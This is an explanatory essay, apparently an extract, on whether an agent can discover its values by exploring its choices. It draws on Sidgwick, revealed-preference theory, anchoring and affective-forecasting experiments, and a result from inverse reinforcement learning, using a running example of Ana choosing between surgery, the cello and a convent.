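# Can an agent learn what it values by exploring all its possible choices?

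## The idea and the terms it needs

How a person can find out what she values is mainly a question for moral philosophy, but it also comes up in decision theory, economics and psychology. One old answer is that an agent (anything that makes choices, most often a person) can find out by examining all its options and noticing which one it chooses. This idea is also common outside philosophy. Rosati (1995) remarks in *Full Information Accounts of the Good* that people often think they could evaluate their options well if they had enough information about all of them at once.

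Suppose Ana could become a surgeon, a cellist or a nun, but only one of them. She is good at anatomy, plays the cello well, and has believed in God since childhood. Each life attracts her on some days. Before she decides, she tries to imagine each one from the first year of training to old age. She expects that she will then find herself choosing one and know what she cared about all along.

Ana is relying on the proposal that *if an agent surveyed every option open to it, the option it then chose would show what it truly values.* This could be true even if nobody ever completes the survey, because it is a claim about what the agent would choose if it did. Ana's evenings of daydreaming are her attempt to approximate the survey. The proposal is loosely worded, though. "Surveyed" could mean several quite different activities, choosing something is not the same as valuing it, and much depends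 on what "show" means.

### Sidgwick's formulation

Henry Sidgwick gives a careful Victorian version of the idea in Book I, Chapter 9 of *Methods of Ethics*, which is about the meaning of "good". He starts from Thomas Hobbes's view that a man calls good whatever he desires. For simplicity, Sidgwick considers only what a man desires for himself rather than for other people, and only what he desires for its own sake rather than as a means to something else.

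Present desire is still a poor guide. A man may want champagne that he knows will disagree with him, or revenge when he knows that reconciliation would serve him better. Sidgwick explains that the man foresees the bad effects but does not feel them in advance, so they do not affect his desire now as they will later. The thing he wants may also disappoint him once he has it. Desire can also be too weak. A prudent man restrains his wish for fine weather or great fame because nothing he does will secure them, yet he thinks them no less good. Sidgwick concludes that what a person actually desires is only an apparent good. He defines the desirable as what a person would desire if she believed she could get it and had a perfect forecast, "emotional as well as intellectual", of having it.

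That covers one thing considered alone. A whole course of life has side effects, and Sidgwick calls what is good once they are all in the balance a person's "good on the whole". The obvious definition would be that Ana's good on the whole is whatever she would seek if she foreknew and vividly imagined everything that would follow from seeking it. Sidgwick finds this insufficient, because some ways of living alter what people want. Suppose the convent would slowly cure Ana of wanting music, so that at sixty she regrets nothing. For Sidgwick the absence of regret is not complete proof that she acted for her good, since people can come to desire a lesser good more than a greater one and live out their days as "a contented pig". (This is no verdict on convents. The same could happen to her in an operating theatre.)

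So he amends the definition to say that a person's future good on the whole is what she would *now* desire and seek on the whole if she accurately foresaw, and adequately realised in imagination, all the consequences of *all* the lines of conduct open to her. "Now" means that Ana decides before entering the convent, with her current desires. She must also compare all the lives open to her, whereas the earlier definition only required her to think through one course and its results.

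Sidgwick admits that it is somewhat paradoxical to claim that people mean anything so elaborate when they talk about someone's good. He still thinks the definition is intelligible and admissible, and he points out that it contains only facts, actual or hypothetical, about what someone would desire, and no dictate of reason. However, he follows Joseph Butler, the eighteenth-century bishop and moral philosopher, in thinking that the calm desire for one's good on the whole has authority over a conflicting impulse, and he would rather define Ana's good as what she would desire if her desires were "in harmony with reason". The definition in terms of foresight and imagination is nevertheless the closest to Ana's project. Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, lists Sidgwick with Richard Brandt, John Rawls, Peter Railton and others as philosophers who developed or endorsed full-information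 accounts, on which what is good for a person is what she would want if fully informed.

### Three ways to explore

Sidgwick's Ana imagines her possible lives. She could also explore them in two other ways, and each gives her something different to go on.

Ana could try to *predict* which life she would choose after long deliberation, using any evidence that helps. Her sister might predict it better than she can, from years of watching her drop one enthusiasm after another and always go back to the cello. So might a stranger with good records of what similar students went on to do. None of the three needs to know what it is like to play in an orchestra or to live under a vow of obedience, because they are predicting only which option Ana would take. Sidgwick's "perfect forecast" is instead about how the outcome would be for the person who reached it, and Ana would make her choice after that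 forecast.

When Ana *imagines* the outcomes, she tries to picture what each life contains, such as the operation that goes wrong at four in the morning, the twentieth performance of the same concerto, or the bell for prayer on a day when she does not believe. The result this time is her reaction now, with her present desires, to scenes that have not happened. Imagining in this sense takes more than a list of true statements about hospitals. Norlin's (1995) review of Rosati's article describes full-information accounts as having the same requirement, that the person comprehend her situation and possible lives "both intellectually and imaginatively". The champagne drinker already meets the intellectual half of this requirement, because he knows the bad consequences the evening will have for him.

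Ana could also *live* the lives she is choosing between. In practice she would sample them, perhaps by spending a summer on a surgical ward, a season as a substitute in an orchestra, and some months as a guest of the convent. In the limiting case, she would somehow live each life to its end and then choose. Living a life would show her things she would otherwise have to guess by imagining it. Sobel mentions someone who would love the taste of pineapple but has never tried it and feels no desire for it. A single bite could correct that when an afternoon of picturing the fruit might not. The resulting reaction belongs to a later Ana, who has already spent time on the ward or in the choir.

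The word "simulate" can refer to predicting, imagining or living a life, which is a reason to be careful with it. If someone built a model of Ana and looked only at which career it ended up with, that would be prediction, no matter how detailed the model was. If Ana studied the model's output to picture her life as a surgeon, she would be imagining that life. If the model had experiences of its own, something in the model would be living that life.

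### Choice, preference and value

A choice is an action, such as Ana signing the conservatory's form and returning the other two unsigned. She chooses from a menu, which is the set of options she has at the time. Here the menu has three options.

A preference is an agent's ranking of one option above another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) describes preferences as subjective comparative evaluations, subjective because they belong to a particular agent and comparative because they set one thing against another. The entry also reports a long dispute among economists and philosophers over whether preferences are anything more than patterns of choice. Mentalists think they are, and hold that preferences are states of mind while choices are actions. One of their arguments is that people have preferences about things they can never choose. For example, someone may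 prefer winning the first prize in a lottery to winning the second, though she can't choose either. A person can also choose without having a preference, as Ana would if she tossed a coin to decide between surgery and the cello.

Choices can depend on beliefs as well as values. Choosing a sweet may express a simple liking, but choosing a course of higher education, the encyclopedia entry's example, depends on what the chooser believes will come of it and how she evaluates those results. If Ana mistakenly believes that surgeons finish work at three every afternoon, she might choose medical school so that she will have time to practise the cello. Anyone who saw only her choice would think she was devoted to medicine.

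Her *value* in this case is music. An agent's values are the things it cares about for their own sake, and they may differ from what it prefers or chooses at the moment. The three items on Ana's menu are, strictly, careers rather than values. She may care about one of them for the sake of several things at once, such as relieving pain, being very good at something difficult, and the company of people who share her faith. Inferring what she cares about from the career she picks is a further step, which Ana takes in passing when she expects to learn from her choice what she really values.

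What Ana values also differs somewhat from what is *good for* her, which was Sidgwick's subject. She might care about her patients for their own sake and wear herself out looking after them. Sobel notes that full-information accounts have traditionally left room for such informed self-sacrifice by allowing that some of a person's informed desires have no bearing on her own good. The two questions are still closely related, because the proposed method for answering both is to improve the chooser's view of her options and see what she chooses.

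Ana may be unable to say whether she prefers the ward to the stage, and the encyclopedia entry separates several conditions that could explain this. She may already have a complete ranking but not have reflected enough to find it. She may not have ranked the two yet, and it may be undetermined which she will come to prefer. Or she may never be able to rank them, like a person who can never say whether the loss of the pyramids at Giza would be worse than the extinction of the giant panda. If Ana already has a ranking, she can discover it by exploring. If either order is possible, she may still form a firm preference by exploring, but it is less obvious that she *found* it. The philosopher Robert Nozick thought that people often give their reasons weight in the act of deciding, rather than discovering weights the reasons already had.

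### Detecting a value or making one

Saying that Ana's choice would "show" what she values can mean two things. On the *evidential* reading, her values exist independently of the exploration, and her final choice is evidence of what they are. On the *constitutive* reading, the outcome of the exploration makes something one of her values. The same careful preparation plays a different role on each reading.

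David Enoch's 2005 essay *Why Idealize?* has an illustration that Sobel quotes. Someone who wants to know the time looks at her watch. She can make the watch more reliable by charging the battery or having a jeweller clean the mechanism. These improvements make sense because the time does not depend on the watch, and a watch in good order is more likely to match it. Now suppose that the time *did* depend on the watch, so that a reading of ten past four made it ten past four. Charging the battery to make the watch more accurate would then be pointless, because whatever the watch read would be the time.

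Ana does her imagining after a night's sleep, talks to surgeons instead of watching hospital dramas, and spends as long on the convent as on the concert hall. These preparations look like charging a watch's battery. On the evidential reading, they help because there is a fact about what she values, and she is more likely to detect it when she is rested and well informed. This reading also implies that she could carry out the survey perfectly and still choose a life that doesn't match what she cares about, just as a watch with a full battery can show the wrong time.

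On the constitutive reading, Ana could not be wrong in that way. If a full survey would end with her choosing the cello for the sake of the music, music is one of her values *because* the survey would end like that. Sobel describes the parallel view of a person's good, saying that for subjectivists the right sort of desire "grounds, not merely tracks" what is good for her. Part of the attraction is that nothing outside Ana determines her good. Loeb (1995), in *Full-Information Theories of Individual Good*, finds it appealing to think that a person's good depends on something in herself, and asks why anyone should take an interest in her own good if it need have no connection with her motivations.

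Enoch observes in his later reply to Sobel, *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*, that philosophers who think along these lines usually privilege some responses over others, typically the better-informed ones. He uses the watch example to argue that they have no good reason to do this.

The two readings may agree about every case. If people would always choose, after a full survey, exactly what they value, the readings would disagree only about which fact explains the other. Socrates raises a similar question in Plato's *Euthyphro* when he asks whether the gods love what is pious because it is pious, or whether it is pious because they love it. Even someone who accepts the constitutive reading has to treat Ana's *actual* exploring as evidence, because only the complete survey would make anything a value, and she will never finish it. Her few weeks of imagining are at best a sign of what she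 would choose if she could finish.

### A conversation at the kitchen table

Ana reaches the end of her exploring, as far as she can take it, and tells her brother.

"I've been through all three lives, and I choose the cello."

"Then now you know what you really value," he says.

"That's true only if I picked it in the right way. I chose the life I was most drawn to, and perhaps I should have chosen the one I'd be least likely to regret."

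"So compare the two methods, and use the better one."

"Better by what standard? And if I find a standard that seems right to me, how do I judge whether I thought about that standard properly?"

Ana faces two regresses. Each decision seems to need an earlier decision about how to decide, and each piece of reflection seems to need a further check on whether she reflected well.

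## What a complete record of choices would reveal

Suppose someone spared Ana both regresses by giving her a notebook that correctly lists what she would choose from every menu she could face. It covers the menu of all three careers, as well as the smaller menus left if the conservatory rejects her or the convent closes. Economists call this mapping from menus to choices a *choice function*. The notebook already contains everything Ana could find out by imagining her choices, so if she can't learn something about her values from it, she can't learn it by observing what she picks.

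The notebook fills up quickly as the options multiply. A set of *n* options has 2ⁿ subsets. One of them is empty and *n* of them contain a single option, which leaves nothing to choose, so the notebook needs 2ⁿ − *n* − 1 entries. For Ana's three careers that makes 4. For ten careers it makes 1,013, and for twenty it makes 1,048,555. (Whole lives, with all their turnings, are far more numerous than careers.)

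### When one ranking fits every choice

Here are two notebooks Ana might receive. They differ in one entry.

| Menu | Steady notebook | Wavering notebook |
|---|---|---|
| surgeon, cellist | cellist | surgeon |
| cellist, nun | cellist | cellist |
| surgeon, nun | surgeon | surgeon |
| surgeon, cellist, nun | cellist | cellist |

The steady notebook fits a ranking of cellist first, surgeon second and nun third, because Ana always chooses the highest-ranked option available. No ranking fits the wavering notebook, because she chooses surgeon over cellist when those are the only two options, but chooses cellist when nun is also available.

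In the wavering notebook, Ana would pick the cello from all three options but switch to surgery if the convent closed, even though she was never going to enter the convent. This breaks what can be called the *removal condition*: if an agent picks an option from a menu, she also picks it from every smaller menu that still contains it. A notebook with exactly one choice for every menu fits a strict ranking (one without ties) if and only if it satisfies this condition. This is the basic result of revealed-preference theory, and it goes back to work by the economists Kenneth Arrow in 1959 and Amartya Sen in 1971.

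Half of the proof is easy. If Ana always takes the highest-ranked option, removing lower-ranked ones can't change what she takes, just as the tallest person in a room is still the tallest after some of the others leave.

For the other half, we build the ranking from a notebook that satisfies the removal condition. If Ana picks the cello from all three careers, the condition implies that she also picks it over surgery alone and over the convent alone, so cellist ranks first. If she would pick surgery over the convent, surgeon ranks second and nun last. This ranking matches her choices from all four menus, and the same steps work whichever career she picks from the full menu.

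With ten careers, the ranking starts with Ana's choice from all ten, followed by her choice from the remaining nine, and so on down. Her choice from any menu is then the highest-ranked career on it. That career got its place when Ana picked it from a set that contained the whole menu, so by the removal condition she picks it from the menu too. The ranking uses only 9 of the 1,013 entries, so if Ana could be sure in advance that she was consistent, she could work out the rest from those nine.

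A notebook is also unlikely to be consistent by chance. Three careers allow 24 different notebooks, since each of the three pairs has two possible entries and the full menu has three. Only 6 of those 24 fit a ranking. With four careers, only 24 of 20,736 do. Someone who found a large consistent notebook would have good reason to think that something orderly had produced it, but it would be harder to say whether that was a set of values.

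### Good reasons for changing one's mind

Sen (1993) argued in *Internal Consistency of Choice* that we cannot determine whether a choice function is consistent without referring to something external to choice, such as objectives, values or norms. If he is right, we cannot tell from Ana's wavering choices alone whether she is confused.

In his best-known example, a dinner guest sees one apple in the fruit basket. She would like it but takes nothing, because she thinks it rude to take the last one. If there had been two apples, she would have taken one. Removing the second apple changes her choice from an apple to nothing, which violates the removal condition even though her values stay the same. She likes apples and cares about manners, and those values explain both choices.

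A menu can also carry information. In 1957, R. Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa described a diner who orders salmon when the restaurant offers only salmon and steak, but orders steak when it also offers frog's legs. He doesn't want frog's legs, but he may think that a cook who attempts them probably knows how to cook a steak. Ana's wavering could have the same kind of explanation. Suppose the prioress, who has known her since childhood, invites only women who she thinks could bear to be poor. If Ana is invited to join the convent, she learns that she could probably live on a musician's income, and she picks the cello. Without the invitation, she worries about money and picks surgery.

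A defender of the removal condition can reply that these examples lump different options together. Taking the last apple and taking one of two apples are different acts, and the guest ranks them differently. That seems right about the apples. But if we distinguish options by menu in every case, so that "cellist, with the convent open" and "cellist, with the convent closed" count as different options, then no two menus share an option and no notebook can break the condition. Deciding which differences belong in an option's description requires knowing which ones Ana cares about, which is what she wanted to learn from the notebook.

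### Choices that change with the framing

Other inconsistencies are harder to defend than the polite guest's. *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* (Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden, 2016) discusses several. In an experiment by Daniel Kahneman, Jack Knetsch and Richard Thaler, some students received a coffee mug and named the prices at which they would sell it. Others had no mug and chose between getting one and getting various amounts of money. Both groups would leave with either a mug or cash, but the median valuation was $7.12 among the sellers and $3.12 among the choosers. In another experiment, office workers chose a free snack for delivery a week later. They were more likely to choose an unhealthy one if they chose in the late afternoon, when most were hungrier, even when the delivery time was the same.

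Few people would think the wording of the question is a good reason to value a mug twice as much. But as Infante and colleagues point out, this doesn't settle whether $7.12 is too high or $3.12 is too low.

One response is to keep only the rankings on which the choices are consistent. In *Beyond revealed preference*, Bernheim and Rangel (2009) rank *x* above *y* if the agent never chooses *y* when *x* is available. In the notebook in which Ana wavers, she never chooses the convent when either of the other careers is open, so surgeon and cellist both rank above nun. She sometimes chooses surgery when the cello is available and sometimes the cello when surgery is available, so neither ranks above the other, and the ranking is only partial. Similarly, suppose a person's two valuations of the mug match the medians. However the experimenter puts the question, she prefers the mug to $2 and $8 to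 the mug. At $5 her answer depends on the question, so the mug and the $5 are unranked.

This relation can't be circular if the notebook is complete. Suppose *x* ranked above *y*, *y* above *z*, and *z* above *x*. The agent has to choose something from the menu of all three, but whatever she chooses, an option ranked above it is available, which contradicts the definition.

This caution can leave the relation ranking very few options. If Ana would choose the convent over the cello in just one situation, say on a feverish night after a funeral, the cello no longer ranks above the convent, even if she would choose the cello in thousands of calmer situations. Bernheim and Rangel accept this because they want a criterion that never overrules choice. Bernheim's *Behavioral Welfare Economics* presents their approach as defining welfare directly in terms of choice, which avoids assumptions about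 underlying objectives that may be impossible to verify. That may be an advantage for a policy analyst, but Ana was asking about those underlying objectives.

### The perfect reasoner in the cafeteria

Many behavioural economists instead treat some choices as mistakes and try to reconstruct what the person would have chosen without the mistakes, a procedure that Infante and colleagues call *preference purification*. Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, for instance, call a decision bad if the person would not have made it with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive abilities and complete self-control. This standard closely resembles the full-information accounts of a person's good.

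Infante and colleagues think purification relies on a strange picture of people, in which a rational agent is trapped inside a psychological shell. The shell distorts what the agent wants to do, and the economist tries to see through it. They test this picture with Joe, who takes cream cake or fruit, whichever the cafeteria displays more prominently. His counterpart, SuperReasoner, has the same feelings but none of Joe's limits of attention, information, intelligence or self-control. They ask whether the display would still affect SuperReasoner.

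The faultless reasoner knows exactly how much good the fruit would do him and how much he would enjoy the cake. If a formula turned those facts into a single correct choice, he could compute it. Infante and colleagues know of no argument that such a formula exists, so they suppose that his reasons don't settle the choice. Like Joe, he still feels drawn to whatever is at the front of the counter, and they conclude that taking it would break no principle of sound reasoning. His choices could therefore vary with the display even though his reasoning is faultless.

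If a fully rational person must have a complete ranking, SuperReasoner would have to fill the gap by inventing a preference, arbitrarily if need be. It would be odd to tell Joe that this invented preference had been his true one all along.

Leonard Savage, who set out axioms for rational choice under uncertainty, once had to fill a gap of this kind. In one problem he preferred a certain $500,000 to a gamble with a 10 per cent chance of $2,500,000, an 89 per cent chance of $500,000 and a 1 per cent chance of nothing. In another he preferred a 10 per cent chance of $2,500,000 to an 11 per cent chance of $500,000. His axioms allowed either preference alone, but not both together. Savage redrew the gambles as prizes on a hundred lottery tickets, noticed that the two gambles in each problem differed only on tickets 1 to 11, and reversed his second answer. He could deduce from the axioms only that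 one of the answers had to change. He wrote that a person must settle such cases by reflection, and that "deduction will typically be of little relevance".

The argument about Joe has limits. Infante and colleagues allow that some choices are plain mistakes, such as paying more than necessary for identical electricity because the tariffs are complicated. Beck (2023), in *The Econ within or the Econ above*, defends purification by distinguishing procedural rationality (roughly, reasoning well) from structural rationality (roughly, having attitudes that fit together). He argues that an account based on structural rationality can do without an inner rational agent. This may free purification from doubtful psychological assumptions, but it doesn't help much with Joe's lunch, because Joe could become coherent by adopting either "always cake" or "always fruit".

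### Consistency that comes from memory

Ana might misread her values even if the choices in her notebook are consistent. Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec (2003) argue in *Coherent Arbitrariness* that people often start with no settled valuation, make a first choice more or less arbitrarily, and then keep their later choices consistent with it.

In the first experiment, 55 students in a business-school class looked at six products, including wine, chocolates and a cordless keyboard. Each student wrote down whether she would buy each product for the last two digits of her social security number in dollars, and then the most she would pay. A random device chose which of the two answers would count, and that answer could lead to a real sale. Students with numbers in the top fifth of the class offered an average of $56 for the keyboard, while those in the bottom fifth offered $16. But over 95 per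 cent of the students valued the keyboard more than a cordless trackball, and the better wine more than the ordinary one.

The students may not have known much about keyboards, so Ariely and colleagues turned to an experience that people could sample in full before pricing it. They played 132 people a high-pitched scream for 30 seconds, then asked most of them a hypothetical question about whether they would listen to it again, for 10 cents in one group and 50 cents in another. Participants then named the lowest payment they would accept for hearing 10, 30 or 60 seconds of it. The average was about 40 cents in the 10-cent group and 60 cents in the 50-cent group, and the gap didn't close over nine rounds. Within each group, people sensibly asked for more money to hear longer noises.

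A further experiment used three different noises and three suggested prices. One group saw the prices in the order 10, 50 and 90 cents, and the other saw them in the reverse order. By the third noise everyone had seen all three prices, but the earliest price had a stronger effect than the latest. Those who had started with 90 cents asked for 63 cents on average, while those who had started with 10 cents asked for 45.

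If this account is right, the removal condition is a poor test for settled values. Ariely and colleagues observe that someone who remembered all her earlier choices, and accepted that preferences should not be circular, would never make circular choices. Suppose that at eleven, after a good rehearsal, Ana told her grandmother that she would rather play the cello than study medicine, and has answered every similar question consistently with that ever since. Her notebook would be as consistent as that of someone with an inborn preference for the cello.

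How often this happens is much less certain than the first results suggested. Fudenberg, Levine and Maniadis (2012), in *On the Robustness of Anchoring Effects in WTP and WTA Experiments*, repeated the product experiment in a laboratory with different students and slightly different goods. When they asked for selling prices, the correlations between the random number and the price ran from −0.108 to 0.207, compared with 0.319 to 0.516 in the original class. Asking for buying prices, as in the original, produced no stronger effect. Ioannidis, Offerman and Sloof (2020), in *On the effect of anchoring on valuations*, registered their plan in advance and had 316 students roll a ten-sided die to produce a price for a bottle of wine. The students with the highest fifth of rolls wanted only 1.07 times as much for the bottle as those with the lowest fifth, compared with 2.2 to 3.5 times in the original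 class, and chance could easily explain the difference between the two groups of rolls. *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, a meta-analysis of the wider literature, reports a large effect overall, but a smaller one or none when the anchor is a random number or when participants have money at stake.

So the keyboard result is weak support for a general theory of preferences. People are also used to putting a price on wine, and Ioannidis and colleagues suggest that anchors may matter more for goods about which people have no clear initial preference. Even in the original experiments, the arbitrary part was mostly the price. When participants ranked an unpleasant noise against other annoyances, such as missing a bus or having a blood test, the random number had no detectable effect on its rank. This gives Ana some reassurance, because her notebook contains choices between careers and no prices.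 Despite the failed replications, a person's record could still be consistent because she remembers it.

### From behaviour to goals

Even a record of what Ana would do in every situation of her life, down to which radio station she turns on, would not determine her goals. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove this in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. Their paper is about *inverse reinforcement learning*, in which a program tries to work out what someone wants from how she behaves.

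The set-up gives the program perfect knowledge of the person's *policy*, π, which specifies what she would do in every state she could be in. An explanation of the policy has two parts. The *reward function*, *R*, represents her goals by assigning a score between −1 and 1 to every action in every state. The *planner*, *p*, represents how she decides, including all her good sense, bias and forgetfulness. It takes a reward function and produces a policy. A planner and reward function together explain her behaviour if *p*(*R*) = π.

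The theorem is that for any reward function and any policy π, there is a planner that produces π from that reward function. To prove it, let *p* be the planner that produces π whatever reward function it receives. For example, Ana might care only about postage stamps, but have a way of deciding that leads her to the conservatory whatever she values.

Nobody would take that explanation seriously, and the usual way to rule out silly explanations is to prefer simple ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that would write the explanation out. By this measure, at least two silly explanations are about as simple as any explanation could be. In one, Ana has no goals and a fixed habit of doing whatever π prescribes. In the other, her only goal is to do exactly what π prescribes, and she has a perfect ability to achieve it. Armstrong and Mindermann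 conjecture, with an informal argument, that a realistic account of Ana would take a much longer program, because it would have to specify all her biases and how strong each one is.

They do prove something about opposite goals, given a reasonable choice of programming language. The reverse of a planner *p*, written −*p*, treats every reward function as its negative, so −*p*(*R*) = *p*(−*R*). When the reversed planner is given the reversed goals, the two minus signs cancel, and −*p*(−*R*) = *p*(*R*) = π.

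Two opposite explanations fit every entry in Ana's steady notebook. The ordinary one is that she likes the cello best, then surgery, then the convent, and always takes the best option available. The perverse one is that her ranking is the reverse and she always takes the *worst*. She would then choose the cello from all three careers because she likes it least, and surgery if the conservatory rejects her because it is the worse of the two that remain. The perverse explanation takes only a couple more symbols to write down, so a preference for simplicity can't rule it out.

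An obvious reply is that Ana should vary the circumstances. Suppose she chooses a conservatory in the city where her sister lives. She may be going for the music or for her sister's company. If the conservatory moved to another city and Ana moved with it, the music would look like the better explanation. Amin and Singh (2016) proved a version of this idea in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Some ambiguity always remains, for instance because doubling all the scores doesn't change which policy is best. They call this ambiguity *representational* and regard it as rather superficial. The ambiguity between music and sister is *experimental*, and an observer can eliminate it by picking the right environments. An observer who can arrange the consequences of the agent's actions freely needs only a few environments. *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning*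 (2017) also uses multiple tasks to resolve the ambiguity that a single fixed environment leaves.

The theorem assumes that the agent behaves optimally in each environment. Following the conservatory to a new city is evidence that Ana loves music if she always does what is best by her own goals, but evidence that she detests it if she always does what is worst by them. Ana would behave identically in every city in both cases, so no experiment with cities can distinguish them.

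A weaker assumption would still exclude the perverse Ana. Many researchers assume that people are *noisily rational*, choosing each option with a probability proportional to the exponential of its value. If Ana would choose the cello over surgery nine times out of ten, then under this model the cello's value is higher by the natural logarithm of 9, or about 2.2 units. But people also make systematic errors, and Armstrong and Mindermann note that these bias the inference. If Ana puts off writing to the convent every evening because she hates writing letters, an observer using this model would conclude that she has little interest in becoming a nun.

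People do infer one another's goals, and often agree about them. Armstrong and Mindermann take this to show that people share assumptions about which goals are likely and what counts as roughly sensible behaviour, and that they can't have learned those assumptions from observation alone. Asking Ana what she values doesn't solve the problem. Answering is something she does, so her answers are already part of her policy, and the perverse Ana would give the same ones.

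Unlike a reader of her notebook, Ana can notice whether she feels glad or unhappy when the conservatory's letter arrives. A woman who hated music and had just chosen it would presumably be miserable. To use her feelings as evidence, Ana has to assume that she feels glad about the things she values. Most people assume this without thinking about it, but no entry in the notebook supports it.

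## Learning one's tastes by imagining and trying

Ana can find out whether the conservatory's letter would make her glad before it arrives. She can imagine opening it, or she can play in an orchestra for a season and notice how she feels. Suppose she has settled tastes but doesn't know them yet, like Sobel's person who has never tried pineapple. Economists have disagreed about how common this ignorance is. In 1976 Tibor Scitovsky argued that people are bad at predicting how much they will enjoy what they choose, and in 1996 Gary Becker argued the opposite. Psychologists have tested this by asking people to predict how they will feel and comparing the predictions with how they later felt.

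### Predicting a feeling

Kahneman and Snell (1992), in *Predicting a changing taste*, gave people ice cream, plain yogurt or a short piece of music every day for a week, and asked them beforehand how their liking for it would change. Their liking often changed, but the changes had little or no correlation with their predictions. The yogurt eaters began with a single spoonful and expected a whole helping the next day to be about as pleasant. It was much less pleasant, and then became more bearable over the week, which they hadn't expected either.

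More life experience may not help people predict their tastes. In *Self-prediction of hedonic trajectories for repeated use of body products and foods* (2006), 20 students and 20 of their parents tried two unfamiliar foods and two body products for eight days. Both groups were poor at predicting how their own liking would change, and the parents did no better than the students. However, the study had only 40 participants, so it could have missed a small advantage for the parents.

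These changes don't conflict with the assumption that Ana's tastes are settled. It may be a fixed fact about her that she tires of vanilla after four days. She would need to know such facts about any career she will work in daily for forty years.

In 1998 the psychologist Daniel Gilbert and four colleagues studied a larger prize, tenure (a permanent post). They asked 33 assistant professors at the University of Texas at Austin to predict how happy they would be, on a scale from 1 to 7, if they got tenure and if they didn't. They compared these predictions with reports from people who had been through the decision there in the previous ten years.

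| Average happiness | With tenure | Without tenure |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted for years 1 to 5 | 5.90 | 3.42 |
| Reported in years 1 to 5 | 5.24 | 4.71 |
| Predicted for years 6 to 10 | 5.65 | 4.97 |
| Reported in years 6 to 10 | 5.82 | 5.23 |

The assistant professors expected the tenure decision to make a difference of about 2.5 points in the first five years. The reports differed by about half a point, which could have been chance. But only seven people in the sample had recently missed tenure, and Gilbert and his colleagues urge caution about that comparison. They also point out that the people who failed may have cared least about succeeding.

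To get round this problem, they followed the same people before and after an event that none of them could control. In 1994 they stopped 57 voters leaving a polling station in the election for governor of Texas, and reached 25 of them by telephone a month later. Supporters of the losing candidate had predicted that their happiness would fall from 5.00 to 4.07, but it was 5.33. They also thought somewhat better of the winner, George W. Bush, than they had before, although he had not yet taken office. Gilbert and his colleagues suggest that people have a "psychological immune system", a set of habits for reinterpreting bad news so that it hurts less, and that people forget about these habits when predicting how they will feel.

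Some of the predictions were accurate. Students without a partner predicted almost exactly how happy people with partners were. Happier Lives Institute's *Affective forecasting* (2025), a review of this research, concludes that people predict very accurately whether an event will feel good or bad. But Ana is choosing between three lives that all attract her, so she needs to know how they compare.

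If she exaggerated every high and low by the same factor, she would still rank the three lives correctly. But she could choose badly if she exaggerated failure more than success. Suppose she could either compete for tenure, with an even chance of getting it, or take a steady job that would keep her happiness at 4.8. If she relied on the predictions for the first five years, she would expect competing to bring an average happiness of 4.66, and she would take the steady job. If she relied on the reports, she would expect 4.98 and compete. The samples are too small for those two figures to be reliable, but the figures illustrate how a person who overestimates the pain of failing could avoid every life in which she might fail.

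### Unhappy about the result, happy in general

Researchers usually ask people to imagine an event and predict how happy they will be "in general" afterwards. Later they ask the same people how happy they are in general, without mentioning the event. Levine, Lench and colleagues (2012), in *Accuracy and artifact*, suspected that people misunderstand the first question. Someone who has just imagined her candidate losing may think she is being asked how she will feel *about the loss*.

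They tested this on 394 students who favoured either Barack Obama or John McCain in the 2008 presidential election. Three weeks before the vote, half predicted how happy they would be in general a few days after an Obama victory, and half predicted how happy they would be about the victory. The two groups' answers were almost identical. Obama's supporters averaged 7.43 and 7.50 on a nine-point scale.

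The researchers also varied the question they asked after the election. McCain's supporters were much happier in general than they had predicted, but about as unhappy *about the result* as predicted. Across both camps, predictions correlated at 0.89 with feelings about the result and only 0.30 with general happiness. Levine and her colleagues asked another set of students how they had understood the "in general" question, and 75 per cent said they had taken it to mean how they would feel when the election came to mind.

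In a further study, most students got a lower exam grade than they had expected, but were happier in general than they had predicted they would be in that case. Their predictions were off by 1.94 points on average. A second group first answered two short questions clarifying what "in general" meant, and their predictions were off by only 0.63 points. The wording therefore accounted for much of the error, but not all of it.

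Timothy Wilson and Daniel Gilbert replied in *The impact bias is alive and well* (2013). They mainly criticized a survey of earlier research that Levine and her colleagues had published alongside their own experiments. They said the survey left out studies that contradicted the claim, misclassified and miscoded others, and merged conditions that were meant to have opposite effects. They also thought the experiments' results could be explained in other ways.

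Levine, Lench and colleagues (2013) replied in *Like Schrödinger's Cat, the Impact Bias Is Both Dead and Alive* that the overall pattern survived all the proposed corrections. The two sides disagreed sharply about one group of seven studies, in which people reported their feelings about an event straight after it. Levine and her colleagues had put the average overestimate in this group at about zero, while Wilson and Gilbert recoded four of the seven studies and put it at half a standard deviation.

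The dispute was partly about whether people who report their feelings two minutes after an event are still thinking about it. Levine and her colleagues tested this in a new experiment. One group read a summary of an article about a child's death and predicted how bad they would feel after reading all of it. Their predictions averaged 4.92 on a nine-point scale. Others read the article. Those who reported their feelings at once averaged 4.33, which was not significantly lower than the prediction. Those who first answered two questions about how well written and absorbing the article was averaged 3.41, and those who first watched a neutral two-minute video averaged 2.93.

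A two-minute distraction made accurate predictions look like large overestimates. Seven studies are too few to settle the dispute about the earlier research, and the new experiments cover only elections, grades and a sad article. But both sides agree that people overestimate how much a single event will change their general mood.

The distinction matters to Ana because if she judged what people value by their everyday mood, she would conclude that they value very little. A McCain supporter who was cheerful again by Friday still cared who was president. Levine and her colleagues mention a study in which people recorded their emotions in electronic diaries before and after the attacks of September 11, 2001. A few months after the attacks, their everyday feelings were the same as before, but they still felt intensely anxious, sad and angry when asked about the attacks.

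Her reaction when she thinks about playing the cello is probably a better sign of how much she cares about music than her overall mood is, and she can also predict it better. But her mood matters too when she chooses a life, and it will depend on how often she thinks about music during a week that also includes commuting, tax returns and colds.

### Asking someone who has been there

Ana could also ask someone who has already lived the life she is considering, instead of imagining it. Psychologists call this *surrogation*, and Walsh and Ayton (2009) describe it as a proposal to disregard imagination entirely. Gilbert and colleagues tested it at a speed-dating event (*The surprising power of neighborly advice*, 2009).

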